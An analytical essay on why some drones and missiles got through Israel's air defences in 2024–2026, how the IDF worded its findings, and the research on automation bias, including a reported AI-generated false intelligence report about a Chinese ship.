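Between July 2024 and March 2026, some drones and missiles got through Israel's air defences, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) usually published a finding on the cause within a day or two. The Israeli air force operates the radars and interceptors and also leads most of these inquiries. A separate branch, the Home Front Command, sounds the sirens and sends alerts to phones. Several similar failures received different findings, even though the IDF judged every case.

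According to AFP's *Israel's David's Sling system failed to intercept Iranian missiles* (2026), Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range threats, David's Sling was originally meant for heavy rockets and cruise missiles, and Arrow hits long-range ballistic missiles outside the atmosphere. The United States has also deployed THAAD, its own system for ballistic missiles, in Israel.

| Place and date | Threat | What the radars detected | Interceptors | Sirens | Official finding |
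|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv, July 2024 | Drone | The drone, for about six minutes | None | None | "Human error" |
| Yavne, December 2024 | Drone | The drone, with gaps | Prepared but not fired | None | Possible civilian aircraft, broken tracking |
| Ben Gurion Airport, May 2025 | Missile | The missile | Israeli and American, both failed | Worked | "Localized technical failure" in an interceptor |
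| Haifa, June 2025 | Missile | The rear section but not the warhead | Fired at the rear section | None, but phones gave an early warning | "Pinpoint technical failure" |
| Ramon Airport, September 2025 | Drone | The drone | None | None | Not identified as hostile, no technical malfunction |
| Ramle, March 2026 | Missiles | The missiles | Fired and failed | None | "Isolated failure" |
| Arad and Dimona, March 2026 | Missiles | The missiles | Fired and failed | Worked | A "statistical event" |

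### Three drones that nobody marked as hostile

At 03:12 on 19 July 2024, a Houthi drone hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv. It killed one man, and eight other people went to hospital (Fabian, 2024, *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes*). The radars had picked it up over the Mediterranean, but nobody marked it as a threat.

The Israeli air force does not rely on automatic target identification for drones. An official told reporters that operators interpret the radar data themselves and discount civilian aircraft, birds and clouds, according to Lappin and Binnie's *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*. The official said someone had labelled the drone "a non-threat target by a human error". The operator therefore had no computer label to trust too much, unlike in the Patriot cases of 2003. The drone approached from the west, as most airliners do, but flew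 much lower, and the air force had expected that attacks might come from that direction.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv* reports that the soldier at the screen either missed the blip or dismissed it, after nine months in which many blips had been false. Another drone was approaching from the east at about the same time and appeared on the same screen. The IDF considered the soldier's mistake a low-grade error that almost any operator could have made, a milder judgement than the navy's on the officers of INS Hanit in 2006.

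If almost any operator could have made the mistake, attributing it to "human error" does little to explain it. The IDF seems to have recognised this, because it responded by doubling the number of radar operators. The Jerusalem Post expected this to double the chance of identifying such a drone, which is impossible if one operator already identifies more than half of them. As with the second Patriot battery near Karbala, a second observer adds little if both tend to make the same mistake. Two people who have watched the same false blips for months will tend to dismiss the same real one.

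The Jerusalem Post also reports that the defence and warning systems recognised the threat when the drone was five minutes away, which is hard to reconcile with the sirens not sounding. Fabian's account, in which the air force tracked the drone for at least six minutes without marking it as a threat, fits better.

In December 2024 another drone from Yemen hit the balcony of a 16th-floor penthouse in Yavne, south of Tel Aviv. It hurt nobody, and the IDF at first attributed the blast to a solar water heater (Ynet, *Following drone strike on central Israel apartment, IDF considers retaliation against Houthis*). This time the operators had been suspicious and had prepared a helicopter and defence systems to intercept the object, according to Israel National News. They held fire because it might have been a civilian aircraft and they could not track it continuously. Ynet adds that the air force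 also tried electronic jamming and scrambled a fighter, but lost track of the drone within minutes.

Holding fire was defensible because the drone was over a populated area and close to aircraft that were not hostile. The failure to sound the sirens, which the inquiry called an error, was harder to defend. It happened because nobody had identified the drone as hostile. The air force commander, Major General Tomer Bar, concluded that his force had "failed to provide security and warning" to civilians. He held the whole force responsible even though the drone had injured no one, whereas the Tel Aviv finding had attributed a death to one operator's mistake.

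On 7 September 2025 a Houthi drone hit the passenger terminal at Ramon Airport, near Eilat, and lightly injured eight people, three of whom were suffering from anxiety. According to Ynet, the air force found that its systems had detected the drone but that nobody had identified it as hostile, so it activated neither interceptors nor alerts. The air force added that there was "no indication of a technical malfunction in the existing detection systems".

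From what is publicly known, the failures at Tel Aviv and Ramon were the same. In each case the radar worked, but a person failed to mark the track as hostile, and the drone arrived with no siren sounded and no interceptor launched. The IDF called the Tel Aviv failure a human error, but for Ramon it only ruled out an equipment fault.

Ran Kochav, a former head of Israeli air defence, told The Jerusalem Post that identification has three stages: detecting the object, establishing what type of aircraft it is, and deciding whether it is friend or foe. He understood the finding to mean that the control unit made a human error at the last stage, and noted that the air force had intercepted other drones from the same attack. Those interceptions are good evidence that the equipment could deal with this kind of drone, but weaker evidence of operator error, because the operator may have had a much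 poorer view of the one that got through.

Sirens sounded in villages near the Egyptian border shortly after 14:00, and the Home Front Command declared the incident over less than ten minutes later. The Jerusalem Post (2025) suggests that the defenders then relaxed and let another drone through. Some local officials thought vigilance in the south had fallen since the war with Iran that June. Both explanations are plausible, but the air force has not endorsed either.

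### How one label controls both interceptors and sirens

Once an operator marks a track as hostile, the air force can assign a weapon to it, and its projected path shows which towns to warn. If the operator wrongly leaves a threat unmarked, neither step follows, and people also lose the warning that would help protect them if an interception failed. When a drone reached Eilat on 24 September 2025, two Iron Dome interceptors missed it, but people had heard a siren (The Times of Israel's *Defense minister threatens to hit Houthis back 'sevenfold'* (2025)).

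Firing and warning need different amounts of evidence because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm. As with the Patriot crews of 2003, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the object is hostile exceeds C ÷ (B + C), where B is the harm that acting prevents if the object is hostile and C is the harm that acting causes if it is not.

Suppose an unidentified object could be either a drone that would kill one person on average if not stopped, or a light aircraft with two people aboard. The air force should fire only if the probability that the object is a drone exceeds 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If the object could be an airliner with 150 people aboard instead of a light aircraft, the threshold is 150 ÷ 151, or more than 99%.

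For a siren, suppose a warning halves the expected deaths, so B is 0.5. A false siren also does some harm, because people stop work and some fall on the way to shelters. If that harm is equivalent to 0.005 of a death, the threshold is 0.005 ÷ 0.505, or about 1%. These figures are invented, but there would still be a gap between the two thresholds if the figures changed a lot. An object with a 10% chance of being a drone should set off the sirens but should not be fired on, and a system that only classifies objects as hostile or not hostile cannot make that distinction.

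Bar had begun to favour broader warnings before Yavne. In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers and injured dozens at a training base near Binyamina. The air force had lost track of it about half an hour earlier and wrongly believed it had crashed into the sea. According to Ynet's *This is how the Hezbollah UAV evaded detection, with fatal results*, analysts later found 90 seconds of radar data that could have shown the drone or a flock of birds. A civilian had also reported a suspicious aircraft, but a helicopter matching the description was flying in the same place. Bar ordered a more permissive alert policy and accepted that it would cause more false alarms. After Yavne he went further and said warnings should be extensive even without a clear identification.

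Nine months later, no siren sounded at Ramon. The wider warnings may have lapsed or not extended to the far south. The operators may also have had no doubts about the drone, in which case a rule for doubtful objects would not have helped. The published finding that the drone was "not identified as hostile" could mean either that an operator judged it harmless or that nobody judged it at all.

The IDF sometimes separates the decision to fire from the decision to warn. In July 2026 it shot down a drone near the Syrian border, and in October it fired at an object near its troops in southern Lebanon. It sounded no sirens either time, in line with its policy. Bar's recommendation to warn without firing would also separate the two decisions.

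### Why operators cannot mark every slow object as hostile

Treating every slow, low object as an attack would be the simplest way to avoid another Ramon, but it would cause many false alarms. The Tel Aviv drone covered 2,600 kilometres in about 16 hours, or roughly 160 kilometres an hour, which is also an ordinary speed for a light aeroplane. Birds are a bigger problem. During the Binyamina attack, the radars showed hundreds of low-altitude targets, but Hezbollah had launched only three drones. If there were 300 targets, an operator who marked them all as hostile would have been right about 1% of the time.

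Some of the objects belong to Israel. A military source told The Jerusalem Post that, before shooting down a drone, the military checks that it is not an Israeli one that has strayed or lost control (*Origin of drone intercepted near Syrian border not yet identified*). The July 2026 drone passed this check. An operator has minutes to identify a drone, but three days later the IDF still did not know whose this one was, even with the wreckage and video. It had ruled out Iran and the Houthis and was considering, among other possibilities, a Saudi drone that had lost control.

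Wider warnings soon produced false alarms. A few days after the Yavne attack, sirens sounded in Ashkelon and near Gaza, and the IDF suspected that a misidentification had set them off (Ynet's *Drone swarm from Yemen*). The IDF defended the sirens as consistent with its policy. That is reasonable under the calculation above, though each false siren does more harm if people stop going to shelters.

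The most recent case was an alert in northern Israel on the weekend of 10 October 2026. Radar detected an object over Lebanon, and surveillance soldiers filmed it before it disappeared, apparently after crossing the border. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF investigates circumstances of recent interceptor launches toward Lebanon* quotes a military source as saying that some officials had thought from the start that it was a bunch of balloons. The IDF concluded on 13 October that it was probably a balloon (Ben Kimon, 2026). But searchers had not found it, and The Jerusalem Post had described it as flying low and fast, which is odd for a balloon unless the wind was strong.

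According to i24NEWS's *IDF says mysterious object that entered Israeli airspace over the weekend* (2026), the IDF explained that drones and birds are hard to tell apart, so it takes no risks once it has identified a threat. That rule applies only after operators have made the difficult decision about whether an object is a threat. It would not have applied in Tel Aviv or at Ramon, where the operators had not identified one.

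### Missiles that failed to meet an interceptor

Nothing in civilian use flies like a ballistic missile, so operators rarely doubt that one is hostile. When the defence fails, the fault usually occurs after identification, so the IDF's findings on missiles concern equipment more than people.

On 4 May 2025 a Houthi missile landed near Terminal 3 of Ben Gurion Airport, Israel's main international airport, and foreign airlines cancelled flights. According to the official statement in Ynet's *IDF Investigation Concludes*, the cause was "likely" a localized technical failure in the interceptor, while detection, the operation of the interception systems and the civilian warnings had all worked. But Israel National News' *Attack on airport* reported that two interceptors had failed. The first malfunctioned, and the second, fired by the American THAAD system, missed.

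The finding explains the first failure but not the second. The IDF had given a similar explanation in December 2024, when a Houthi missile hit a playground in Jaffa. The Jewish Chronicle reports that an interceptor malfunctioned, but also that interceptors had missed at both high and low altitude. In a layered defence, one malfunction lets a missile through only if the other layer also fails.

On 22 June 2025, an Iranian missile's warhead separated in flight and hit a public square in Haifa. The defenders had launched interceptors only at the missile's rear section. The air force had not detected the warhead, so no siren sounded, but the Home Front Command had sent an early warning to phones and most people were already looking for shelter. The Times of Israel (2025) reports that three people were lightly hurt, while Ynet's *IDF confirms Iranian warhead hit Haifa without siren after system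 glitch* reports eight wounded.

The IDF called this a "pinpoint technical failure" in detection. It could also be described as a mistake about which object was the threat, as in Tel Aviv. The different wording may be justified, because software must distinguish a warhead from its debris at several kilometres a second, whereas people distinguish drones from birds. But the finding does not state whether an operator saw both objects or could have redirected the interceptors. If an operator could have redirected them, this was partly a failure of override.

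On 9 March 2026 two Hezbollah missiles hit central Israel. One damaged a daycare centre in Ramle and lightly wounded 14 people, and the other hit a commercial satellite station near Beit Shemesh and wounded two. Fabian (2026) reports that interceptors failed to stop either missile and that no sirens sounded in the areas they hit. The defenders launched interceptors, so they must have regarded the missiles as hostile, and misclassification cannot explain the missing sirens. Warnings depend on a missile's projected path, so the system may have predicted impacts elsewhere, but the IDF has not said why the sirens did not sound.

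"Isolated failure" describes how often something happens but doesn't explain why. It is also an odd description of two missiles that hit different places in the same attack, each without an interception or a siren, which suggests a common cause. The IDF said it had made adjustments to improve interception of similar threats from the north, so it had apparently found something it could correct.

### What a 92 percent interception rate implies

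The IDF usually publishes an overall interception rate alongside its account of a failure. On 22 March 2026, about three weeks into a new war with Iran, it said that it had intercepted 92% of the ballistic missiles Iran had fired. Several outlets gave the total as more than 400, and Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* gave about 440. The number that got through is:

400 × (1 − 0.92) = 32

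With 440 missiles, about 35 would have got through. But a military spokesman said the same day that only four had directly hit Israeli territory. Both figures can be true if most of the others fell on open ground, or if the spokesman did not count scattered cluster munitions as direct hits. The number of direct hits is closer to what the public cares about, but it depends partly on Iranian aim and luck, so it is a poor measure of how well the interceptors work.

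Rates for other threats vary widely:

| Threat | Published figure | Number that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Drones from all fronts, to October 2024 | 221 hits from about 1,200 drones | 221, or 18% |
| Missiles from Yemen, to May 2025 | More than 95% of "dozens" intercepted | Fewer than 5 in every 100 |
| Houthi drones, to September 2025 | More than 98% of about 150 intercepted | Fewer than 3 |
| Iranian ballistic missiles, 28 February to 22 March 2026 | 92% of about 440 intercepted | About 35 |

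The figure for Houthi drones is not quite consistent with the hits on Tel Aviv, Yavne and Ramon, which alone account for three drones, exactly 2% of 150. The total is also doubtful, because The Jewish Chronicle had reported 170 Houthi drones nine months earlier. The counts may differ in whether they include drones that American forces shot down.

Kochav called the 98% rate a "paradox of success" because it does not reassure people at a closed airport. The rate is also of little use for judging individual decisions. An operator who ignores a drone lowers it no more than a faulty interceptor does, so a high rate does not show whether the operators or the interceptors need attention.

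### Chance and choice at Arad and Dimona

On the evening of 21 March 2026, Iranian missiles hit the southern towns of Dimona and Arad. The air force had fired David's Sling interceptors at both missiles and missed. The missile that hit Arad carried a 450-kilogram warhead, according to Israel Hayom's *Why did the interception fail?*. The religious website Hidabroot reported 53 casualties in Dimona and 88 in Arad, including people treated for shock or anxiety. The sirens had worked, but many of those hurt were not in shelters.

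The air force published its preliminary findings the next morning. Hidabroot reports that the air force described the failure as a statistical event, with no systemic malfunction or negligence, and saw no connection between the two misses. Israel National News adds that the air force ruled out human error and that David's Sling had intercepted two other Qadr missiles that night.

Asked about the misses by The Jerusalem Post (2026), Kochav listed three possible causes: a technical fault in the radar, the interceptor or the links between systems; the choice of which interceptor to use; and chance. Every interceptor has some probability of missing even when its crew do everything correctly and no part breaks, because the target may wobble or the seeker may get a poor view of it.

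Two missed interceptions in one day are consistent with chance. Iran had fired about 440 missiles in 22 days, an average of 20 a day. If each had an independent 8% chance of getting through, at least two would do so on about 48% of days.

David's Sling's own record that night is more telling. It engaged four Qadr missiles and missed two. If its miss rate were the overall 8%, the chance of two or more misses in four attempts would be:

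1 − 0.92⁴ − (4 × 0.08 × 0.92³) = 0.034

If David's Sling intercepts ballistic missiles at the 92% rate for all the systems together, the chance of that night's result is about 3%. If it misses 30% of them, the chance is about 35%, or roughly ten times as high. This comparison overstates the evidence, because people are examining that night because it went badly, and four missiles are a very small sample. But it is a reason to ask for David's Sling's separate record against ballistic missiles, which the IDF has not published.

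The IDF's other statements also fit poorly with pure chance. Brigadier General Gilad Keinan, the air force's chief of staff, spoke of a "chain of glitches" that did not necessarily stem from an operator. On Monday the military confirmed to AFP that the system involved was David's Sling, which AFP said had malfunctioned. "Malfunctioned" may be AFP's own word, and translation may explain part of the confusion, since the Hebrew *takala* can mean either a malfunction or a mishap. Zitun's *'Bad incident': IDF says drone detected but not shot down* quotes the IDF's first statement on Tel Aviv, which likewise used both "human error" and "malfunction".

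Two days after the attack, a colonel in the air-defence command gave The Jerusalem Post a more specific explanation. He said that "there are mistakes, like in any other technological system", that the Arad case was unique, and that "it is clear to us what happened there". His unit was changing how it operated and deployed its systems as a result. If investigators know what went wrong and can make it less likely, calling the miss "statistical" omits its cause. Israel National News also reported that the IDF had ruled out operator error and was still looking into technical causes.

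The choice of interceptor matters even if nothing malfunctioned. David's Sling normally covers threats from 40 to 300 kilometres away, while Iranian missiles come from about 1,500 kilometres away. David's Sling first shot down an Iranian ballistic missile in June 2025. The Defence Ministry announced successful tests of an upgrade on 11 February 2026, less than three weeks before the war. One security official told Calcalist that Arrow 3 was "the ultimate answer" and that Israel has to stop Iranian missiles outside the atmosphere.

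Suppose that out of every 100 of these missiles, David's Sling misses 30 and Arrow 3 misses 8. An investigator who examined each of the 30 misses separately might find no fault in any of them and attribute them all to chance, even though 22 of them would have resulted from choosing the weaker interceptor.

Three weeks earlier, a missile had killed nine people in Beit Shemesh. Senior officials told Ynet (2026) that the air force had not fired an Arrow at it, and that an Arrow would have been significantly more likely to succeed than the interceptors the air force used. An IDF official denied any policy of limiting interceptors. The IDF therefore had a warning about the choice of interceptor before Arad, but that doesn't mean it should have chosen differently.

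The case for using David's Sling rests on stocks more than on price, although it costs about 1 million shekels ($320,000) a shot against a little over 2 million for Arrow 3. New interceptors can take two or three years to make. If Iran has 100 missiles left and Israel has 60 Arrows, then 40 missiles will have to face David's Sling on some night or other. With the miss rates above, and one interceptor for each missile, the expected number that get through is:

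(60 × 0.08) + (40 × 0.30) = 16.8

Firing an extra Arrow over Arad would move the risk to another town on another night without changing this total, unless the Arrows would have outlasted the war anyway or some missiles threatened more harm than others. Arad is a dense residential town and Dimona is next to Israel's main nuclear site, so there was an argument for giving them the better interceptor. Israel does not disclose its interceptor stocks, so outsiders cannot tell whether saving Arrows was prudent.

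It is also unclear who chose the interceptor. Ynet writes that the air-defence command decides under a policy set by the air force commander. Kochav spoke of commanders deciding in real time, while Israeli officials quoted in All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* stressed that the system itself decides. These accounts are compatible if software picks the interceptor by rules that commanders have set and can override. In that case the operators may well have made no error, as the air force found, and the decision that most affected the odds of interception was made before the missiles took off. It is fair to call a miss under a given policy a "statistical event", but that does not show that the policy was sound.

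### Revised findings and classified audits

Several initial explanations were later corrected or contradicted. The IDF first blamed a water heater at Yavne and a failed interceptor at Haifa, then recognised that enemy weapons were responsible in both cases. After the Ramon attack, Al Bawaba's *Major Failures Exposed* (2025) cited an Army Radio report that the drone had not been detected in time, but the air force's own finding contradicted that report.

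The clearest reversal concerned the Eilat drone of September 2025, when the explanation for the failed interception changed within two days from a difficult target to defective equipment. The initial inquiry found no technical failure in the interception systems and pointed to late detection of a low, slow target, according to a Kan News report cited by ch10.co.il. The next day, Israel National News reported that the air force had identified why Iron Dome missed and had corrected the problem. On 26 September, Bar said that the cause was "a technical failure in one of the air defense systems" (IDF's *Commander of the Israeli Air Force at an Iron Dome Battery* (2025)).

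This is a reason for caution about the other early findings. The air force does not appear to have published a final report on Ramon, Ramle, or Arad and Dimona, so the preliminary findings remain the official account. Fast analysis is not necessarily careless. The colonel said that 25 engineers are on duty at any moment to analyse each salvo, including successful interceptions, and that work which took days in June 2025 now takes minutes. The engineers are trying to improve the defence before the next salvo, so they need to work out which setting to change, not whether a commander chose the wrong policy.

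The State Comptroller of Israel's *State Comptroller Report December 2025* (2025) includes an outside audit of aerial defence, but that audit is classified in full. A companion audit, published in part, found that the defence establishment had not corrected the main deficiencies the comptroller had identified in 2020 in the protection of critical facilities.

Matanyahu Englman, the State Comptroller of Israel, visited Dimona and Arad the day after the missiles hit. He disclosed in a statement that before the war began he had given the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of staff a secret report on air defence. He urged them to "learn the lessons now", but he could not say whether those lessons concerned operators, equipment or the choice of interceptor because the report was secret.

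## When operators trust or reject an automated alarm

When an operator correctly rejects a false alarm, there is no damage to investigate, so these decisions seldom get an inquiry. The best-known example involved a false warning of nuclear attack.

### Petrov and the satellite warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Tension was high, Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The Oko satellite warning system reported that an intercontinental missile had taken off from the United States, then reported four more. The satellites had actually picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

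Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. His training had taught him to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and five made little sense as an opening move. He was also an engineer who knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Neither radar nor telescopes confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, but it became stronger with every minute that passed.

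Accounts agree that Petrov did not pass the warning on as genuine, but they differ on what he did instead. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that he decided not to alert his superiors. In other versions, he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. Keeping silent would have taken the decision away from them, whereas a call would have let them weigh his judgement against the machine's warning and disagree with him. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, drawing on a 1999 Washington Post report, writes that alerting his superiors was his job.

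The claim that Petrov "saved the world" is less certain. It assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on the satellites' warning alone, but the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to survive a first strike and then retaliate. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) dates the story's popularity in the Western media to 1993, ten years after the event, and much of the detail comes from interviews with Petrov himself.

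Even the modest version of Petrov's story is a good example of an override, but the conditions were unusually favourable. He had minutes to decide, other sensors to consult and a technical understanding of the system. The false alarm was also implausible because it showed so few missiles, which was his best argument for doubting it. If the same fault had shown 500, that reasoning would have favoured believing the alarm.

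### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported on 18 September that this was false and that an analyst had produced the report with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report "immediately set off alarm bells". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the other press accounts summarise its story.

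The analyst worked for Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

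Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, attributes the boarding preparations to two of CNN's sources; ynet attributes them to all four. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

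CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. As Keating points out, CNN's story also does not explain how the error was discovered. Officials may have followed a rule that required a check before boarding a foreign ship, or one of them may have been uneasy. Such a rule would be a safeguard that other commands could copy. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch answered CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond either.

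Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who had information about the manifest and could presumably have compared it with the chatbot's answer. The description fits the commanders less well, because they learned that AI was involved only when they examined the report. Until then, they had been trusting a familiar document from a human colleague. Teaching them to be sceptical of machines would not have helped unless the report had been marked as machine-assisted.

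Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident, with "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". The same loss of visibility contributed to the shootdown of the F/A-18 near Karbala in 2003, when one Patriot unit's wrong report made another unit more confident in its own report.

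The main difference from the air-defence cases is that the officials had more time. A cargo ship travels slowly, and nobody had to board it within a minute. The officials could still go back to the evidence behind the report, which allowed them to stop the operation.

### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Incidents cannot show how often people make mistakes with an automated aid, because nobody counts the times they use one correctly, but experimenters can count both. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that involved watching gauges and responding to abnormal readings. Some students had only the gauges, while others also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them what to do. The gauges were always right, but the computer was highly reliable rather than perfect.

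When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without a computer. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65% of cases. These are the errors of omission and commission described earlier. An attentive student could have avoided all of them, because the correct information was on the screen.

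The result is sometimes taken to mean that people are better off without such an aid, but that depends on how often it fails and how hard the task is. Let u be the share of events that people detect unaided, and r the share that the aid announces. In the experiment, having the aid cut the detection of unannounced events to 59/97, or about 61%, of the unaided rate. If people respond to every announcement, their total detection rate with the aid is:

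r + (1 − r) × 0.61 × u

Setting this equal to u gives the value of r at which the aid starts to help:

| Share of events people detect unaided | Share the aid must announce to break even |
|---|---|
| 97% | 93% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 50% | 28% |

The calculation ignores false announcements and assumes that people's attention drops by the same proportion in harder tasks, which nobody has shown. But it explains why automation bias alone is not a reason to remove the automation. A crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles would detect and sort few of them by hand, so even a flawed system improves their chances.

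Professional experience does not reliably protect operators from trusting a false alarm. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator. When a false engine-fire message appeared while the other engine indications were normal, the pilots who received it shut the engine down. Pilots also tended to remember supporting signs that had not been there, much as sailors on the Vincennes remembered a climbing airliner as descending.

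Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a weapons decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a drone's missile at it, and then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and in about two thirds of cases in the larger of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell substantially as a result.

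This shows that people will change a decision to kill on worthless advice, but it does not show that they were reasoning badly. Suppose a participant is 70% sure of having seen a civilian and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. If the robot says "enemy", the chance that it is right becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The participant should switch. The mistake is the 80% figure, which nothing in the experiment justified. The students in the 1999 study had less excuse, because they could check the computer against gauges that never failed. A Patriot crew's situation is usually closer to the drone experiment, since the crew sees a symbol on a screen and has no independent view of the target.

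Trust also varies with what people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge.

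If this curve applies to soldiers, a short introductory course could leave an operator more credulous than no course would. The survey cannot establish this because the researchers measured people's existing knowledge instead of assigning it, and people who seek out AI may differ in other ways from those who avoid it. The respondents were also members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong.

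Operators can also wrongly ignore an alarm that has often been false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that were real. If a quarter of alarms are real, an operator who does this and cannot tell real alarms from false ones will ignore about three quarters of the real ones. The soldier who dismissed the drone approaching Tel Aviv in 2024 had seen false blips for nine months.

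### How the Army and Navy taught different habits

People also learn from their employer how much to trust automation. Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, chose Patriot and Aegis to illustrate this because the two systems give crews similar settings for identification and firing.

The Army's official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. The training that Hawley criticised reinforced this preference for automation. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's remark that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

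The Navy tended to rely more on its sailors than on automation. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify aircraft, and they can do this manually even when the system is running automatically. The 1991 manual that contains the warning about faulty IFF also describes their training as "a never-ending process". On this reading, the crew of the Vincennes disregarded a system that was correct, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted one that was incorrect.

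The description of the Army is well supported, but the Vincennes is a poor example of bias against automation. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, though Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew had correct figures for height and speed, but no identification from the system that they could have rejected.

The comparison also cannot separate the effects of habits from those of circumstances. A cruiser has a room full of people to share the work, while a Patriot control station has only a few. The Patriot crews were watching for missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the crew of the Vincennes were in a gunfight. In December 2024, a month after CSET published its brief, the crew of the Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, and investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on technology. Either the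 Navy's habits had changed since 1991, or its crews had never been as sceptical as the manual suggested.

The same brief also compares Airbus and Boeing airliners. Airbus's controls stop the pilot from pushing the aircraft beyond set limits, while Boeing's let the pilot override those limits. Both companies' aircraft are very safe. Kahn and colleagues argue that accidents become more likely when a manufacturer departs from its own design philosophy or fails to explain a change, as Boeing did with the flight software involved in the 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people.

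Patriot's standby arrangement in 2003 added a human check to a system still running in automatic mode. The officer whose order set off the launch near Karbala was therefore working with a system that mixed two approaches, automatic operation and human control.

### Remedies and their measured effects

**Training with planted errors** has some of the best evidence. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked significantly more of the underlying readings before accepting a diagnosis than the others did, though they still didn't check everything they should have. A study of 24 people is too small to show much about how many wrong diagnoses operators accept.

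In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many events that the system failed to announce. People can check a recommendation when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when an alarm fails to sound. In the same experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which is a reason to doubt how much the Israeli air force gained by doubling its radar operators after the Tel Aviv drone.

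Another approach is to show operators how confident the machine is. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with a computer that advised them on ice buildup. Half knew only how reliable the computer was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw these updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

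A system can report high confidence in a wrong classification, so confidence figures can also mislead operators. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence figure based on the same criteria would probably have been high. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people an AI model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make the joint decisions more accurate. For accuracy to improve, people also need some knowledge that the model lacks.

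For IFF, it may be more useful to tell operators how often the equipment fails. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated a soldier's identification device in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. The device marked anyone who did not return a friendly signal as "unknown". Participants who were told how often the "unknown" response was correct relied on it more appropriately than those who had to work this out themselves. The new watch on the Gettysburg lacked this information about the ship's IFF.

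Designers can also leave out the recommendation and show only the evidence. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose which unit should fire at which target. When the automation was usually right, its occasional errors hurt people's decisions more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. But reliable automation also made people faster, and a crew under missile attack may need that speed more than protection from occasional errors.

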